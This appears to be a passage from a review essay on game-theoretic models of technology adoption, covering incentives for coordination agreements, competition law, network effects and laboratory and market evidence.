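In Ogbo and colleagues' detailed comparison of budgets and allocations, fines sometimes produce more coordination than rewards, although their abstract says rewards "consistently" do better than punishment. In the b_H = 6 market, fines usually do better at moderate allocations. Fines lead by at most about 7.5 percentage points, at u ≈ 0.9 and γ ≈ 0.3, while rewards lead by 1.5 points in the example the paper gives. In the b_H = 3 market, rewards lead over a wider range and by as much as 31 points, but fines lead by 11 points at u ≈ 0.9 and γ ≈ 0.6.

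Paying firms to sign also attracts cheats, which can explain why fines sometimes work better than rewards. At u = 0.9 and γ = 0.3 in the b_H = 6 market, every signatory receives 0.27 for participating. This is just enough to make firms that sign and cheat risk-dominant against firms that stay out. Cheats are also risk-dominant against compliant firms, so cheating tends to take over under rewards. A fine of 0.63 reverses the first comparison. Cheats now lose to firms that stay out, those firms lose to compliant signatories, and compliant signatories lose to cheats. The market therefore keeps cycling among the three and consists of compliant firms part of the time.

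The advantage of rewards in fiercely competitive markets (α of 0.5 or less) grows with imitation strength (β). Ogbo and colleagues suggest that β may vary between societies because of their institutions and culture, so the same budget would achieve more in some countries than in others, but they have no measurements of β to support this.

Another weakness of the comparison is that equal budgets do not mean equal spending. If every firm complies, a reward of 1 per firm costs the third party 1 per firm, while a threatened fine costs nothing. In the b_H = 3 market, the third party pays each firm 1 to bring about an agreement that raises the firm's profit by 0.5 compared with an all-H market. The reward is a transfer, not a pure loss, but somebody has to fund it. An institution that cared about its spending could reasonably choose fines even where they bring somewhat less coordination.

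Ogbo and colleagues relate their results to evidence that financial incentives speed up technology adoption, including a review of 80 studies from 45 countries and a subsidy for cutting machines in Pakistan. Those incentives were meant to get more firms to adopt a technology, whereas the aim in the model is for one firm in each pair to forgo the better one. The evidence therefore supports rewards as a policy tool but has little bearing on agreements to choose different technologies.

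### Can firms rely on the payment?

The 2020 model assumes that the H-firm pays the L-firm after earning its profit. If the H-firm can't be made to pay, the L-firm in the b_H = 6 market at α = 0.5 earns only 1, when it could have earned 2 by using H. A firm that expects this will not sign the agreement. In the b_H = 3 market at the same α, a firm facing an H rival prefers L even without payment, so once the firms have settled who gets H, they can keep to their choices without a court to enforce them.

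Repeated dealing could enforce an agreement without a court if firms can change technology fairly often. Suppose the two firms in the b_H = 6 market renew their agreement each year, and both return to H permanently if either breaks it. An H-firm that withholds a payment of 1.5 then loses 0.5 in every later year, so it will pay if it values each year's profit at more than 75% of the previous year's. If it owes 2.5, the threshold is 83%. Technologies that last for decades weaken this threat, because the L-firm cannot retaliate until it replaces its equipment.

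Fair payments also require both firms to know b and c. If an H-firm proposing a deal claims that its technology earns 4 when it really earns 5, it would offer 1 instead of 1.5. It would keep 3, and its partner would get 2, no more than the partner could earn by using H itself. Every unit of hidden profit moves half a unit from the L-firm to the H-firm, so the L-firm needs access to its rival's accounts. Even honest firms can misjudge a new technology. If H turns out to earn 2 instead of 5, a proposer that has promised a fixed payment of 1.5 loses 0.5, while its partner still earns 2.5. Setting the payment as a share of actual profit would spread that risk but make access to the accounts even more important.

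### Would the agreement be legal?

Competition law creates a more basic difficulty. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Its examples include agreements that share markets and those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A promise to leave the better technology to a rival in return for money probably falls under this ban. Prohibited agreements are automatically void, so a firm could not enforce the compensation or the penalty in court. Article 101 also covers informal concerted practices and decisions by associations of firms, so running the scheme through a trade association would not avoid the problem.

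Firms have been fined for breaking the ban on limiting technical development. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) concerned carmakers' conduct over systems for cleaning diesel exhaust between June 2009 and October 2014. The carmakers had removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would clean emissions beyond the legal requirements, and the Commission treated this as a restriction of competition by object, as EUbusiness reported. Volkswagen and BMW were fined more than €875 million, according to Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021). Although the carmakers agreed to behave alike and firms in the adoption game agree to differ, a promise to stay with L also limits technical development.

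In the United States, plain agreements between competitors to divide territories or customers are "almost always illegal", according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). People who knowingly make them risk up to ten years in prison, and companies risk fines of $100 million or more. In a case similar to the model's side payment, the FTC stopped a dialysis company from buying five clinics from a competitor and paying it to close three others. An agreement about technologies need not divide customers, so its legality would depend on what the firms promised and how the agreement affected competition.

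European law allows some cooperation between competitors. Article 101 allows an exemption for an agreement that improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and does not let the firms eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1067* (2023) applies this exemption to specialisation agreements, in which one firm stops making a product and buys it from a competitor. The regulation runs until June 2035, covers only parties with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and excludes agreements whose object is to fix prices for third parties or to allocate markets or customers.

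Under a specialisation agreement, a firm that stops making H buys it from its rival and can go on selling it, so the two still compete for customers. In the model's deal, by contrast, the H-firm earns b because nobody else sells H. Two firms that make up most of a market would also exceed the 20% limit. Their agreement would not automatically be illegal, but it would need an individual assessment.

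The model counts only firms' profits, so it leaves out one reason for the law's suspicion of these agreements, which is that they may harm customers. If H and L cost the same, two firms that split between them earn b_L + (1 − 2α)b_H more in total than if both use H. In the b_H = 6 market, this gain is 2 at α = 0.5 and 5.6 at α = 0.2. At α = 0.2, 3.6 of the gain is benefit that the firms would have lost by competing with each other. If they would have lost it through lower prices, their customers pay for that part of the gain. Agreements therefore look best for firms in the markets where they may harm customers most. A stronger case for allowing them would need evidence that customers value having both technologies on offer, or that competition wastes resources without lowering prices.

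### Safety pledges between AI developers

A pledge to develop AI safely needs no compensation between the parties, because both promise the same thing. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize, where unsafe work is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, safe work is collectively better once the risk exceeds 33%, but developers tend to work unsafely until it reaches 78%. Punishing all unsafe work can suppress it even at low risk, where the model counts speed as beneficial. Punishing only developers that sign a pledge and break it avoids suppressing beneficial speed and still reduces unsafe work between the two thresholds. In that range, signatories also work unsafely against rivals that refuse to sign.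 In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a similar race without pledges. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, but people chose unsafe work more often after their rival had done so and when they were falling behind. The evolutionary model fits this behaviour best with very weak imitation (β = 0.01) and frequent mutation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that the model, at its main settings, predicts a fall in unsafe play from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. It also reports a pilot in which a Qwen language model never chose unsafe work in the technology version of the race. In a different model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the threat that everyone will race later can give developers a reason to hold back now, even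 without an enforceable pledge.

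## What changes when firms compete in groups or are linked in networks?

With two firms, it is easy to be different from one's rival, because there is only one rival to differ from. In their 2020 paper, Ogbo and colleagues also consider groups of N firms in which up to μ can use H without hurting each other. They call μ the market's demand for H. (The section on chance used the same letter for the mutation rate.) If k of the N firms use H, the profits are:

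H-firm: b_H − c_H if k ≤ μ, and (αμ/k)b_H − c_H if k > μ

L-firm: b_L − c_L if k ≥ μ, and (α(N − μ)/(N − k))b_L − c_L if k < μ.

The market therefore has room for μ firms on H and N − μ on L, and firms on the crowded side share a reduced benefit. With N = 5, μ = 2, α = 0.5, b_H = 6, b_L = 2 and costs of 1, the profits are:

| Firms using H | Each H-firm | Each L-firm | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
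| 0 | | −0.4 | −2 |
| 1 | 5 | −0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | | 1 |

No firm gains by switching alone when two or three firms use H, but the group earns 8 less in total when three do. If a third firm moves from L to H, its own profit stays at 1, while the profits of the two firms already on H fall from 5 to 1 each.

The drop is this large because of how the formula applies α. If three firms only shared the demand for two, each would keep two thirds of the benefit and earn 3. But the formula also multiplies the shared benefit by the full factor α as soon as one firm too many adopts H. This sudden fall keeps firms on L. Without it (α = 1), all five firms would use H and earn 1.4 each.

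When the technologies cost the same and at least μ firms already use H, another firm gains by becoming the kth user only if k is less than αμr. Here αμr is exactly 3, so the third firm is indifferent. The group settles at three H-firms if α is 0.6 and at four if α is 0.7, and all five use H once α exceeds 5/6.

These values of α are not comparable with those in the two-firm game. For N = 2 and μ = 1, the group formula gives each of two H-firms α/2 of the benefit, so α = 0.5 in the group game corresponds to α = 0.25 in the two-firm game. An even split, which is α = 0.5 in the two-firm game, would need α = 1 in the group game.

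If groups of five form at random from a large population, the replicator equation leads to a single stable mixture, because adding H-firms to a group never raises H's profit or lowers L's. With the numbers in the table, 71% of firms use H and the average profit is 0.90. Only about 12% of the groups have exactly two H-firms, which would give an average profit of 2.60.

### Agreements in groups

A group can agree that exactly μ firms will use H and divide the total profit equally, which gives each of the five firms 2.6 before the arrangement cost. Only the firms that propose the deal share this cost, whereas in the two-firm model the compensation split it between both firms. A firm that accepts a deal without proposing one keeps its full 2.6, so every firm would like a deal but would prefer that another firm propose it.

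This sets a limit on the arrangement cost. Compare proposers with firms that accept deals, never propose them and use H when there is no deal. The risk-dominance test gives equal weight to every possible number of proposers. Over groups with one to five proposers, a proposer's share of the cost adds up to

ε(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 2.28ε.

Proposing affects the deal only when nobody else proposes, in which case it raises a firm's profit from 0.2 to 2.6. Proposers therefore have the advantage if 2.28ε is less than 2.4, that is, if ε is below about 1.05.

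The same calculation for other levels of demand, taking whichever default technology makes waiting more attractive, gives these limits:

| Demand for H (μ) | Highest ε at α = 0.5 | Highest ε at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| 5 | No gain from a deal | No gain from a deal |

Ogbo's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Technology Adoption Coordination and the Application of Commitment*, concludes that agreements are crucial when the best group is highly diverse, which means that μ is intermediate. The table supports this at α = 0.9, where the limit is highest at μ = 2. At α = 0.5, however, the limit keeps rising until μ = 4, where an agreement has to keep only one firm off H to save the other four from the sudden fall. The general point holds, because agreements do nothing when there is room for every firm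 on H, but agreements need not be most useful when the best group is most diverse.

Some firms may not propose even when the market passes the test. Suppose ε = 1 in the μ = 2 market and all firms accept deals. In a large population, proposing is as profitable as waiting when about 21% of firms propose. At that share, about 31% of groups have no proposer and so make no deal. The average profit is 1.9, compared with 0.9 if deals are impossible and 2.4 if every firm proposes.

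A group also has to decide what to do if one firm refuses to sign. If the refusal cancels the agreement and the other four go back to H, the refuser earns at most 1, so it should have signed. But the other four might go ahead without it, two using H and two using L. If the refuser then uses L, the four earn 3 each before costs, which is more than if it had signed, because they don't have to compensate it. If it uses H, all five earn 1. At α = 0.5 the refuser earns 1 either way, and at any higher α it would choose H. An agreement among most of the firms in a market is therefore much less secure than an agreement among all of them.

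### Networks of firms that want to differ

A firm on a network competes only with the firms it is linked to. The Teesside group studied square lattices, in which firms sit on a grid and each has the same number of neighbours, and scale-free networks, in which most firms have a few links and a small number of hubs have very many. *Shake on It* (Ogbo, Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and Han, 2022) studies networks of technology firms, and Ogbo's thesis covers both kinds of network.

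The shape of the network made little difference in the thesis, which calls the outcome "not sensitive" to network structure but compares only two kinds, lattices and scale-free networks. Without agreements, coordination and average payoffs were slightly higher in scale-free networks than on lattices. With agreements, average payoffs were similar in both when competition was fierce, and slightly lower in scale-free networks when it was mild. Agreements helped in much the same conditions as in a population where any firm can meet any other. Ogbo and colleagues leave a network version of the later model, which adds rewards and fines, to future work.

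The payoffs may partly explain this. Where H dominates, as in the b_H = 6 two-firm market at α = 0.5, it hardly matters who a firm's neighbours are. Where firms want to differ, a firm that adopts H makes L more attractive to its neighbour, and if the neighbour moves to L, H becomes more attractive to the next firm along. A local excess of H therefore tends to correct itself instead of spreading. Once two firms have signed an agreement, they split b + c − ε wherever they are in the network.

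Small networks show that a network's shape can still matter in principle. On a square lattice, firms could alternate between H and L like the squares of a chessboard. In the b_H = 3 two-firm market at α = 0.5, each H-firm would then earn 2 per neighbour and each L-firm 1, the same as in an arranged split but without any agreement. Three firms that all compete with each other can't alternate in this way, because two of them must use the same technology, and they settle with two on H and one on L.

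Whether firms reach the chessboard depends on how they revise their choice of technology. A best-responding L-firm surrounded by H-firms stays with L, because H would earn it only 0.5. A copying firm in the same position sees its neighbours earn 2 while it earns 1, so it switches to H and its profit falls to 0.5. The Teesside models use the copying rule, which keeps breaking up the chessboard. This may partly explain why the lattice had no advantage, and a study with best-responding firms could find a larger effect of network shape.

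The result also depends on what a study measures. Suppose a hub has ten partners that deal only with it. If the hub uses H and the partners use L, 9% of firms use H. If they swap technologies, 91% do. In both cases, every linked pair uses different technologies and the ten links yield a total profit of 30. A study that measures coordination or profit per link would therefore find no difference, but the hub would earn 20 in the first case and 10 in the second.

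### How clusters help an innovation get started

In a matching game, a firm that adopts a technology makes its neighbours more likely to adopt it, and they in turn influence their own neighbours. The shape of the network can therefore determine whether an innovation spreads or dies out. Kreindler and Young's bounds hold for every network if there is enough noise and the payoff gain is large enough, and the network's shape matters most when those conditions are not met.

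In the earlier game, two firms that deal with each other each earn 1 + g if both use the new technology, 1 if both use the old one and nothing if their technologies differ. With g = 1, a firm adopts the new technology once more than a third of its partners have it. Suppose the firms are arranged in a ring and each deals with the two nearest firms on either side. If three firms in a row have the new technology, the next firm along adopts it because two of its four partners have it, and the firm after that then adopts for the same reason. Three adopters can therefore convert the whole ring, however many firms it contains. If every firm dealt with every other, more than a third of all firms would have to adopt before the rest followed.

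This result depends on the overlap between partners. Suppose each firm still has four partners, but no two of them are connected except through that firm. A firm next to a group of adopters then has only one adopter among its partners (25%), so it keeps the old technology. The new one would spread only if the payoff gain were above 2, while on the ring any positive gain is enough.

The contagion threshold, which the economist Stephen Morris introduced in 2000, measures this. It is the highest tipping share at which a technology can spread from a limited group of adopters to the whole network, so a higher threshold makes spreading easier. The threshold is 50% on the ring and 25% on the network without overlaps. It never exceeds 50% in any network (*Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks*, 2010), so only a risk-dominant technology can spread this way.

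Clustering does not always help a technology spread, however. In the random networks studied in *How Clustering Affects Epidemics in Random Networks* (2012), it raises the contagion threshold when firms have many links and lowers it when they have few. A firm with ten partners and a tipping share of 25% needs three of them to adopt, which is more likely if the partners are linked to each other. A firm with three partners needs only one, so links between its partners don't help it reach its tipping share, and they take the place of links that could have carried the technology to new parts of the market.

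Even a random network can help a better technology win. *The nxn game on a random network*, an online textbook chapter, simulates the g = 1 game with 100 players, 30 of whom start with the better option. This is below the tipping share of 33%, so the population almost always settles on the worse option when everybody can meet everybody. When each player has only about two randomly chosen contacts, most players end up with the better option.

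As a rough calculation, if a firm has exactly two partners and each has a 30% chance of using the better technology, there is a 51% chance that at least one uses it. One out of two is above the tipping share, so about half the firms would gain from the better technology at once, although only 30% of the market has it. The example is favourable because the starting share is just below the tipping share. If firms have two partners on average rather than exactly two, about 13% have none and change technology only by random experiment.

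### How clusters keep two technologies alive

Clusters can also protect an old technology. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017), building on Morris, gives the exact condition for a group to keep its own convention: every member must have at least a fraction q of its links inside the group, and every outsider must have less than q of its links to the group. When the group's convention is the new technology, q is the tipping share.

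In an example with two groups of five firms, each firm deals with the other four in its group and with one firm in the other group. One group uses the new technology and the other uses the old one, and g is again 1. A firm in the old group has 20% of its partners on the new technology, which is below the tipping share of 33%, so it keeps the old one. A firm in the new group has 80% of its partners on the new technology, so it keeps the new one. Both technologies survive, although a firm in the old group earns 4 from its five partners and would earn 10 if its whole group switched.

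A group must be more tightly knit to keep the old technology than to keep the new one. Firms using the old technology must have more than two thirds of their links inside the group, while firms using the new one need only one third. If each firm had three partners in the other group instead of one, 43% of the partners of a firm using the old technology would be using the new one, and the old technology's group would switch.

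This kind of coexistence depends on each technology being locally common, unlike coexistence in the adoption game. *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* reports Morris's general result that a network with a low contagion threshold has equilibria in which both options survive.

*The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015) found a similar pattern with human participants who had to agree on a word. In groups of 24 on spatial or random networks, the most popular word reached only 33% of participants on average, while every group that mixed freely agreed on one word before the experiment ended. The study could not show how long the local conventions would have lasted.

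Occasional mistakes make this kind of coexistence less durable. If one firm in the old group adopts the new technology by mistake, each of the other four has two of its five partners using it (the mistaken firm and the partner in the other group). That 40% share is enough to make them switch if they revise before the first firm goes back. Turning the new group back to the old technology would take three mistakes. In a fully mixed market of 100 firms, switching to the new technology would take about 34 mistakes at nearly the same time. A market of small groups can switch one group at a time, with only one mistake needed in each.

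*Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010) reports simulations on model social networks and a real network of co-authors. Clusters protected the convention with the lower payoff and split the population. But when players also changed strategy at random, the same clusters let a minority with even a tiny payoff advantage take over the whole network. Clusters can thus preserve an old technology or help remove it, depending on how often firms experiment and how long a period is considered.

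Firms that can decide together can switch technologies without waiting for a mistake. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) cites Reich's argument that, if groups of players can coordinate, one should assess the cohesion of a set of groups rather than a set of individual players. Suppose three firms all deal with each other and each has one outside partner on the old technology. A firm that switched alone would earn nothing. If all three switch, each earns a total of 4 from the other two, instead of a total of 3 from its three partners. All three gain, so none needs compensation, unlike when two firms divide H and L between them.

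### Firms that run both technologies

A firm on the border between two groups may pay to use both technologies. *Diffusion of innovations in finite networks* (2019) calls this the bilingual option and says it makes spreading easier by raising the contagion threshold. In the network without overlapping partners and with g = 1, a firm with one adopter among its four partners earns 3 with the old technology, 2 with the new one and 5 minus the extra cost with both. If the extra cost is 0.5, the firm uses both. Its other partners can then use the new technology with it, so they add it too. A firm drops the old technology once all its partners have the new one. The innovation can therefore spread through a network where it would have stopped without the bilingual option.

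But at a higher cost, the option to run both technologies can stop an innovation that would otherwise have spread. Suppose firms in a ring have only two partners each, g is 0.5 and running both technologies costs 0.75. A firm between an adopter and a non-adopter earns 1 with the old technology, 1.5 with the new one and 1.75 with both. If it could not run both, it would adopt the new technology, and the next firm would then do the same. Instead it runs both, so the next firm can keep using the old technology with both its partners. That firm earns 2 and would earn only 1.75 if it added the new technology. The new technology therefore stops spreading, and the two technologies coexist on either side of a firm that runs both. An adapter or converter could have the same effect, so making technologies compatible does not always help the better one spread.

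### Central firms

A well-connected firm can speed up the spread of an innovation, even when it is the wrong one. Becker (2020), in *The Network Dynamics of Social and Technological Conventions*, simulated 1,000 agents with an average of 20 links each. Every agent started with a different technology. Agents switched to whichever technology had the highest payoff given their neighbours' current choices, except that 10% of the time they copied a random neighbour. A technology that lost its last user could not return, so the first technology to take over was permanent.

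When all agents had the same number of links, the population settled on the best technology in about 70% of runs, compared with only about 15% in the most centralised networks. Populations in centralised networks settled faster, but speed did not cause the poor choices, because populations in which everyone observed everyone settled faster still and nearly always on the best technology.

Suppose a hub has ten partners that deal only with it, and all eleven firms start with different technologies. If the hub revises first, it looks at all ten alternatives and picks the best. But there is a 10 in 11 chance that a partner revises first, and that partner copies the hub's technology because it has no other firm to match. Once three partners have done this, another technology must pay more than three times as much for the hub to switch. The hub is in the best position to compare technologies, but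 it sees fewer alternatives as more partners copy it. In a market where everyone deals with everyone, each firm sees all the technologies before any has become popular, so the best one wins at once.

Firms on Becker's lattices also did well, choosing the best technology in more than 99% of runs. The neighbours of the firm with the best technology adopt it before any rival becomes popular, and it then spreads through overlapping neighbourhoods, as on the ring.

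Centralisation has a much smaller effect in markets with only two technologies. Becker found that the better option prevailed in 99% of runs in the least centralised networks and 96% in the most centralised. The two technologies start with about the same number of hubs, so neither has much of a head start. With ten options, the share in the most centralised networks had already fallen below 80%. Central firms are therefore a greater danger early in an industry's life, when many designs compete, than in a contest between two established standards. Becker recommends setting up standards bodies before a convention emerges, so that somebody compares all the options first.

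When a better technology challenges an established one, a single mistake by a central firm can start a change in either direction. Suppose the hub and its ten partners all use the old technology, with g = 1. If the hub adopts the new one by mistake, every partner wants to follow, and the hub has a reason to keep it once four have done so. If all eleven firms use the new technology, a mistake by the hub can return them to the old one, provided seven partners follow before the hub corrects itself. In a fully mixed market, the better technology is safer because it takes more mistakes to dislodge. With a hub, it keeps only the smaller advantage of needing fewer followers.

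These models treat hubs as ordinary firms with more links, but a central firm may also have more to lose. *Do Ties Really Bind* (2014) found that firms at the centre of the commercialisation network opposed a new standard more, while firms at the centre of the knowledge network opposed it less. The strongest resistance came from firms that were central commercially but on the edge of the knowledge network, perhaps because they had the most invested in the existing technology. By contrast, Kikuchi found that among 17 large banks, the more central ones adopted SWIFT gpi, a service for international payments, significantly earlier. To predict whether a central firm will help or hinder a new technology, one would need to know its payoffs as well as its position.

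## Do experiments and real markets behave as the models say?

Most contests between technologies happen only once, so it is hard to measure in a real market whether firms gain by matching their rivals or differing from them. Internet access in the United States was an exception. In 1997 two groups of equipment makers, one led by US Robotics and one by Rockwell, introduced 56K modems, which could download data up to twice as fast as earlier ones. The two kinds performed equally well but were incompatible, so a customer whose modem did not match the internet provider's got only the old speed. People in the industry expected providers to settle on one standard.

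Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2006), in *Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war*, found that internet providers tended to split between two technologies rather than converge on one. They studied more than 2,200 providers in 2,300 local calling areas. Customers almost always dialled a provider within their local area, so each area can be treated as a separate market. If four providers in an area each chose by tossing a coin, they would split two and two 37.5% of the time. Real local markets split evenly more often than independent random choice predicts.

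National totals could not have revealed this. The two standards had similar numbers of providers, but the totals would have been the same if each provider had chosen by coin toss, or if half the towns had settled on one standard and half on the other.

Two other influences could distort the comparison. First, providers in the same town share local conditions, such as customers who happen to favour one modem. This would push them towards the same choice, so ignoring it would tend to hide differentiation. Second, each provider's choice affects its rivals' choices, and theirs affect its own. To deal with the second problem, Augereau and colleagues used the fact that providers' territories overlap only partly. A rival that also serves other towns faces different customers there, which shifts its choice for reasons unrelated to the provider they are studying. They then modelled each provider as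 choosing according to what it could expect rivals with those characteristics to do. Under several ways of allowing for hidden differences between firms and places, a provider was less likely to adopt a standard as more of its local competitors adopted it.

Providers were therefore in a differentiation game, even though their customers wanted a common standard. The adoption game leaves out customers, so it cannot represent this preference. In the modem market, sales to both consumers and providers stayed well below what the market could have supported. They rose only after the International Telecommunication Union introduced a third standard, incompatible with both existing standards, which the market quickly accepted. *Adoption Delay in a Standards War* (Rysman, 2003) shows how sales can stay low in a model where firms divide between the standards and consumers respond by waiting.

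### Do one population mix and two populations sort?

The modem study measures how firms respond to rivals, but not whether repeated revision leads to the predicted shares. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested that in a laboratory with these payoffs, where H stands for Hawk and L for Dove:

| | Other plays H | Other plays L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 15 |
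| L | 3 | 9 |

In a single population, theory predicts a stable mixture in which H is played two thirds of the time and everyone earns 5 on average. When two populations play only against each other, it predicts that everyone in one will play H and earn 15, while everyone in the other will play the alternative and earn 3.

Seven of the eight sessions had 12 students and one had 10. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. Players could switch at any moment and saw their opponents' average choice and payoff on a screen. For ten periods they played against everyone else, and for the other ten only against the opposite half of the room. Nobody told them when this changed, and the payoffs and the display stayed the same.

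With one population, the share on H reached about two thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two, the groups moved apart but had not fully sorted by the end of the period:

| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups' shares of H | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
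| Total payoff as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

Chance alone would produce a 21-point difference between two groups of six. I think the sorting was incomplete mainly because the periods were too short, since the total payoff was still rising when they ended. Oprea and colleagues describe an older experiment in which players had only 10 to 16 rounds and all chose at once. In that experiment, two populations stayed near the mixture in 81% of cases and came close to full sorting in 14%. Firms that replace equipment every few years may never sort much further than that.

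The experiment also tested which group gets H. Under the replicator equation, the group that starts with more H-players gets it, however small its lead. The computer gave players random choices at the start of each period, but these mattered only when the share of H-players began above two thirds in one group and below two thirds in the other. After any other start, players usually returned to the previous period's arrangement. When a start that mattered favoured the group that had ended the previous period with H, that group got H again about 90% of the time. When it favoured the other group, each was about equally likely to get H. A firm's memory of who had H last time may therefore matter more than a small lead in current shares.

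*Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games* tests the intermediate cases with the same payoffs and 144 students in six sessions. Each session had two groups of 12, and the experimenters varied the share of a player's payoff that came from the other group. With these payoffs, theory predicts mixing when that share is below 50%, full sorting when it is above 67%, and a hybrid in between.

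| Weight on the other group | Predicted gap in H shares | Observed gap in the last minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 20% or 40% | 0 points | 0 to 13 points |
| 60% | 83 points | About 15 points in three sessions; 31, 37 and 65 in the others |
| 80% | 100 points | 70 to 95 points in five sessions; 45 in the other |
| 100% | 100 points | 93 points on average |

The theory's predictions hold up well at the two extremes but not in the hybrid case, where half the sessions at 60% looked like ordinary mixing. A later study by Benndorf and colleagues tested 48 variants of such games and again found the theory largely right, with some systematic deviations.

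The 2016 data also differ from the predictions in two smaller ways, which suggest how people make mistakes. Mixed groups used H somewhat less than predicted. In sorted groups, nearly all the deviations came from the L side, where up to almost 20% of players used H. At full separation, more than 95% of players on the H side used H. *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game* (Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez, 2017) shows that noisy best response predicts both the shortage of H in mixed groups and the incomplete sorting.

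The logit rule also accounts for the lopsided errors. With noise of K = 1, it predicts 61% H in the single-population mixture instead of 67%. With two populations, it predicts that 99.6% of one group and 5% of the other use H. The second group errs more often because an L-player facing H-players loses only 3 by switching, while an H-player facing L-players loses 6. But the researchers suggest another cause, that players on the losing side deliberately held out for the outcome that would pay them 15. In some sessions at 80%, the lead changed several times.

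Both explanations matter for firms. In the b_H = 3 market at α = 0.5, the split is less unequal, so the L-firm has less reason to contest it. But the L-firm still loses much less than the H-firm by deviating, so noise should weaken the sorting on the L side there too.

Payoffs that differ between the groups from the start may help them settle on different choices. Blázquez de Paz and Bigoni varied the payoff difference in a two-population Hawk–Dove game and found that people reached efficient outcomes more often when the groups were unequal. They argue that inequality can reduce the weaker group's loss from a mismatch and make some outcomes fairer.

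Arigapudi and colleagues predict that small samples of information prevent sorting, but none of these experiments tests this. Both of the continuous-time designs above showed players the exact current shares on screen.

### Do groups stay with the worse option?

In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) tested lock-in in the laboratory, where there is no dispute about which option is worse. According to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), players never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty rounds of competition, even when it had a large head start.

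Each market had only four people, though, two of each type, like two buyers and two sellers. Players earned more when their platform had more people of the other type and fewer of their own. In one version, everyone earned 9 after fees if all used platform A and 7 if all used B, and a person alone on either platform earned 1. B had a monopoly for the first five periods, and then players chose freely between the platforms for ten.

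With these payoffs, one person could start the move from B to A. If a single seller switched, a buyer who followed would earn 7 and one who stayed with B would earn 2. In a market of a hundred firms, one firm's switch would hardly change anyone's incentives. The result is therefore good evidence that a few people can leave a bad standard, but weak evidence about large markets.

Coordination on A is also fragile. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students and changed one payoff for some of them. A player on B with both players of the other type, but no one else of their own type, earned 19 instead of 8. This situation is not an equilibrium, and the change did not affect the best replies, the guaranteed minimum payoffs or the risk dominance of A. With the original payoffs, A's share stayed above 80% from the ninth period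 on, except in the monopoly phases. With the higher payoff, it was below 30% in the last ten periods.

Heggedal and Helland conclude that people learn from their own past payoffs instead of reasoning about equilibria, so someone who once earned 19 on B tends to return to it. Heggedal and Helland also find that an initial monopoly for the inferior platform made a later switch to the better one less likely, which contradicts the original finding.

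The evolutionary models predict these results better than equilibrium selection theory does, because they average over everything a player meets along the way. If both types use A in the same proportion, the inflated payoff raises A's tipping share from 37% to 49%. In a second pair of games, where B was the better platform, a similar change raised B's tipping share from 44% to 54%, and coordination broke down there too. Heggedal and Helland give these percentages as mixed equilibria and note that, if people played them, the better platform would become more common. If the percentages are instead read as tipping shares, they imply that the better platform would become less common, as it did.

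Other platform experiments also fit the idea that markets are less likely to tip to a riskier option. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality, even where both could have survived. But in a treatment where the better platform was not risk-dominant, its share hovered around 50 to 60%, according to Heggedal and Helland.

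### Does the size of the payoff matter?

Two matching games can have the same tipping share and still differ in how much a wrong choice costs. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three such games. Groups of eight played one of them for 75 periods with changing partners. A risky option paid 45 if both players chose it and 0 if only one did. The safe option differed between the games:

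| Safe option pays against the risky one | Safe option pays against itself | Tipping share of the risky option | Payoff gain from all choosing the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 40 | 20 | 80% | 125% |
| 42 | 12 | 80% | 275% |

Under the replicator equation, a group moves in the same direction in all three games, but faster in the first, where the profit differences are largest. In the experiments, people responded faster when the differences were larger, but they also ended up on the safe, less profitable option more often. When the differences are small, noisy choices keep a group from settling quickly, which gives it more chance to reach the better outcome.

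The last column suggests a second explanation. The game with the weakest incentive to avoid mistakes also offers by far the largest reward for coordinating on the risky option, so people who look beyond the next round have more reason to try that option in the third game than in the first. The experiment shows that the tipping share is not enough to predict behaviour, but it does not fully separate the two explanations.

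In *Social Network Effects on Coordination*, Zhang and Bolton (2012) varied payoffs and the links between players. Their 160 participants played 20 rounds in groups of eight, with two or three neighbours each. Adopting cost a player either 100 or 130 and earned 80 from each neighbour who also adopted. With two neighbours, adoption is worthwhile if each neighbour's chance of adopting is above 62.5% at the lower cost or 81% at the higher one. With three neighbours, the thresholds are 42% and 54%.

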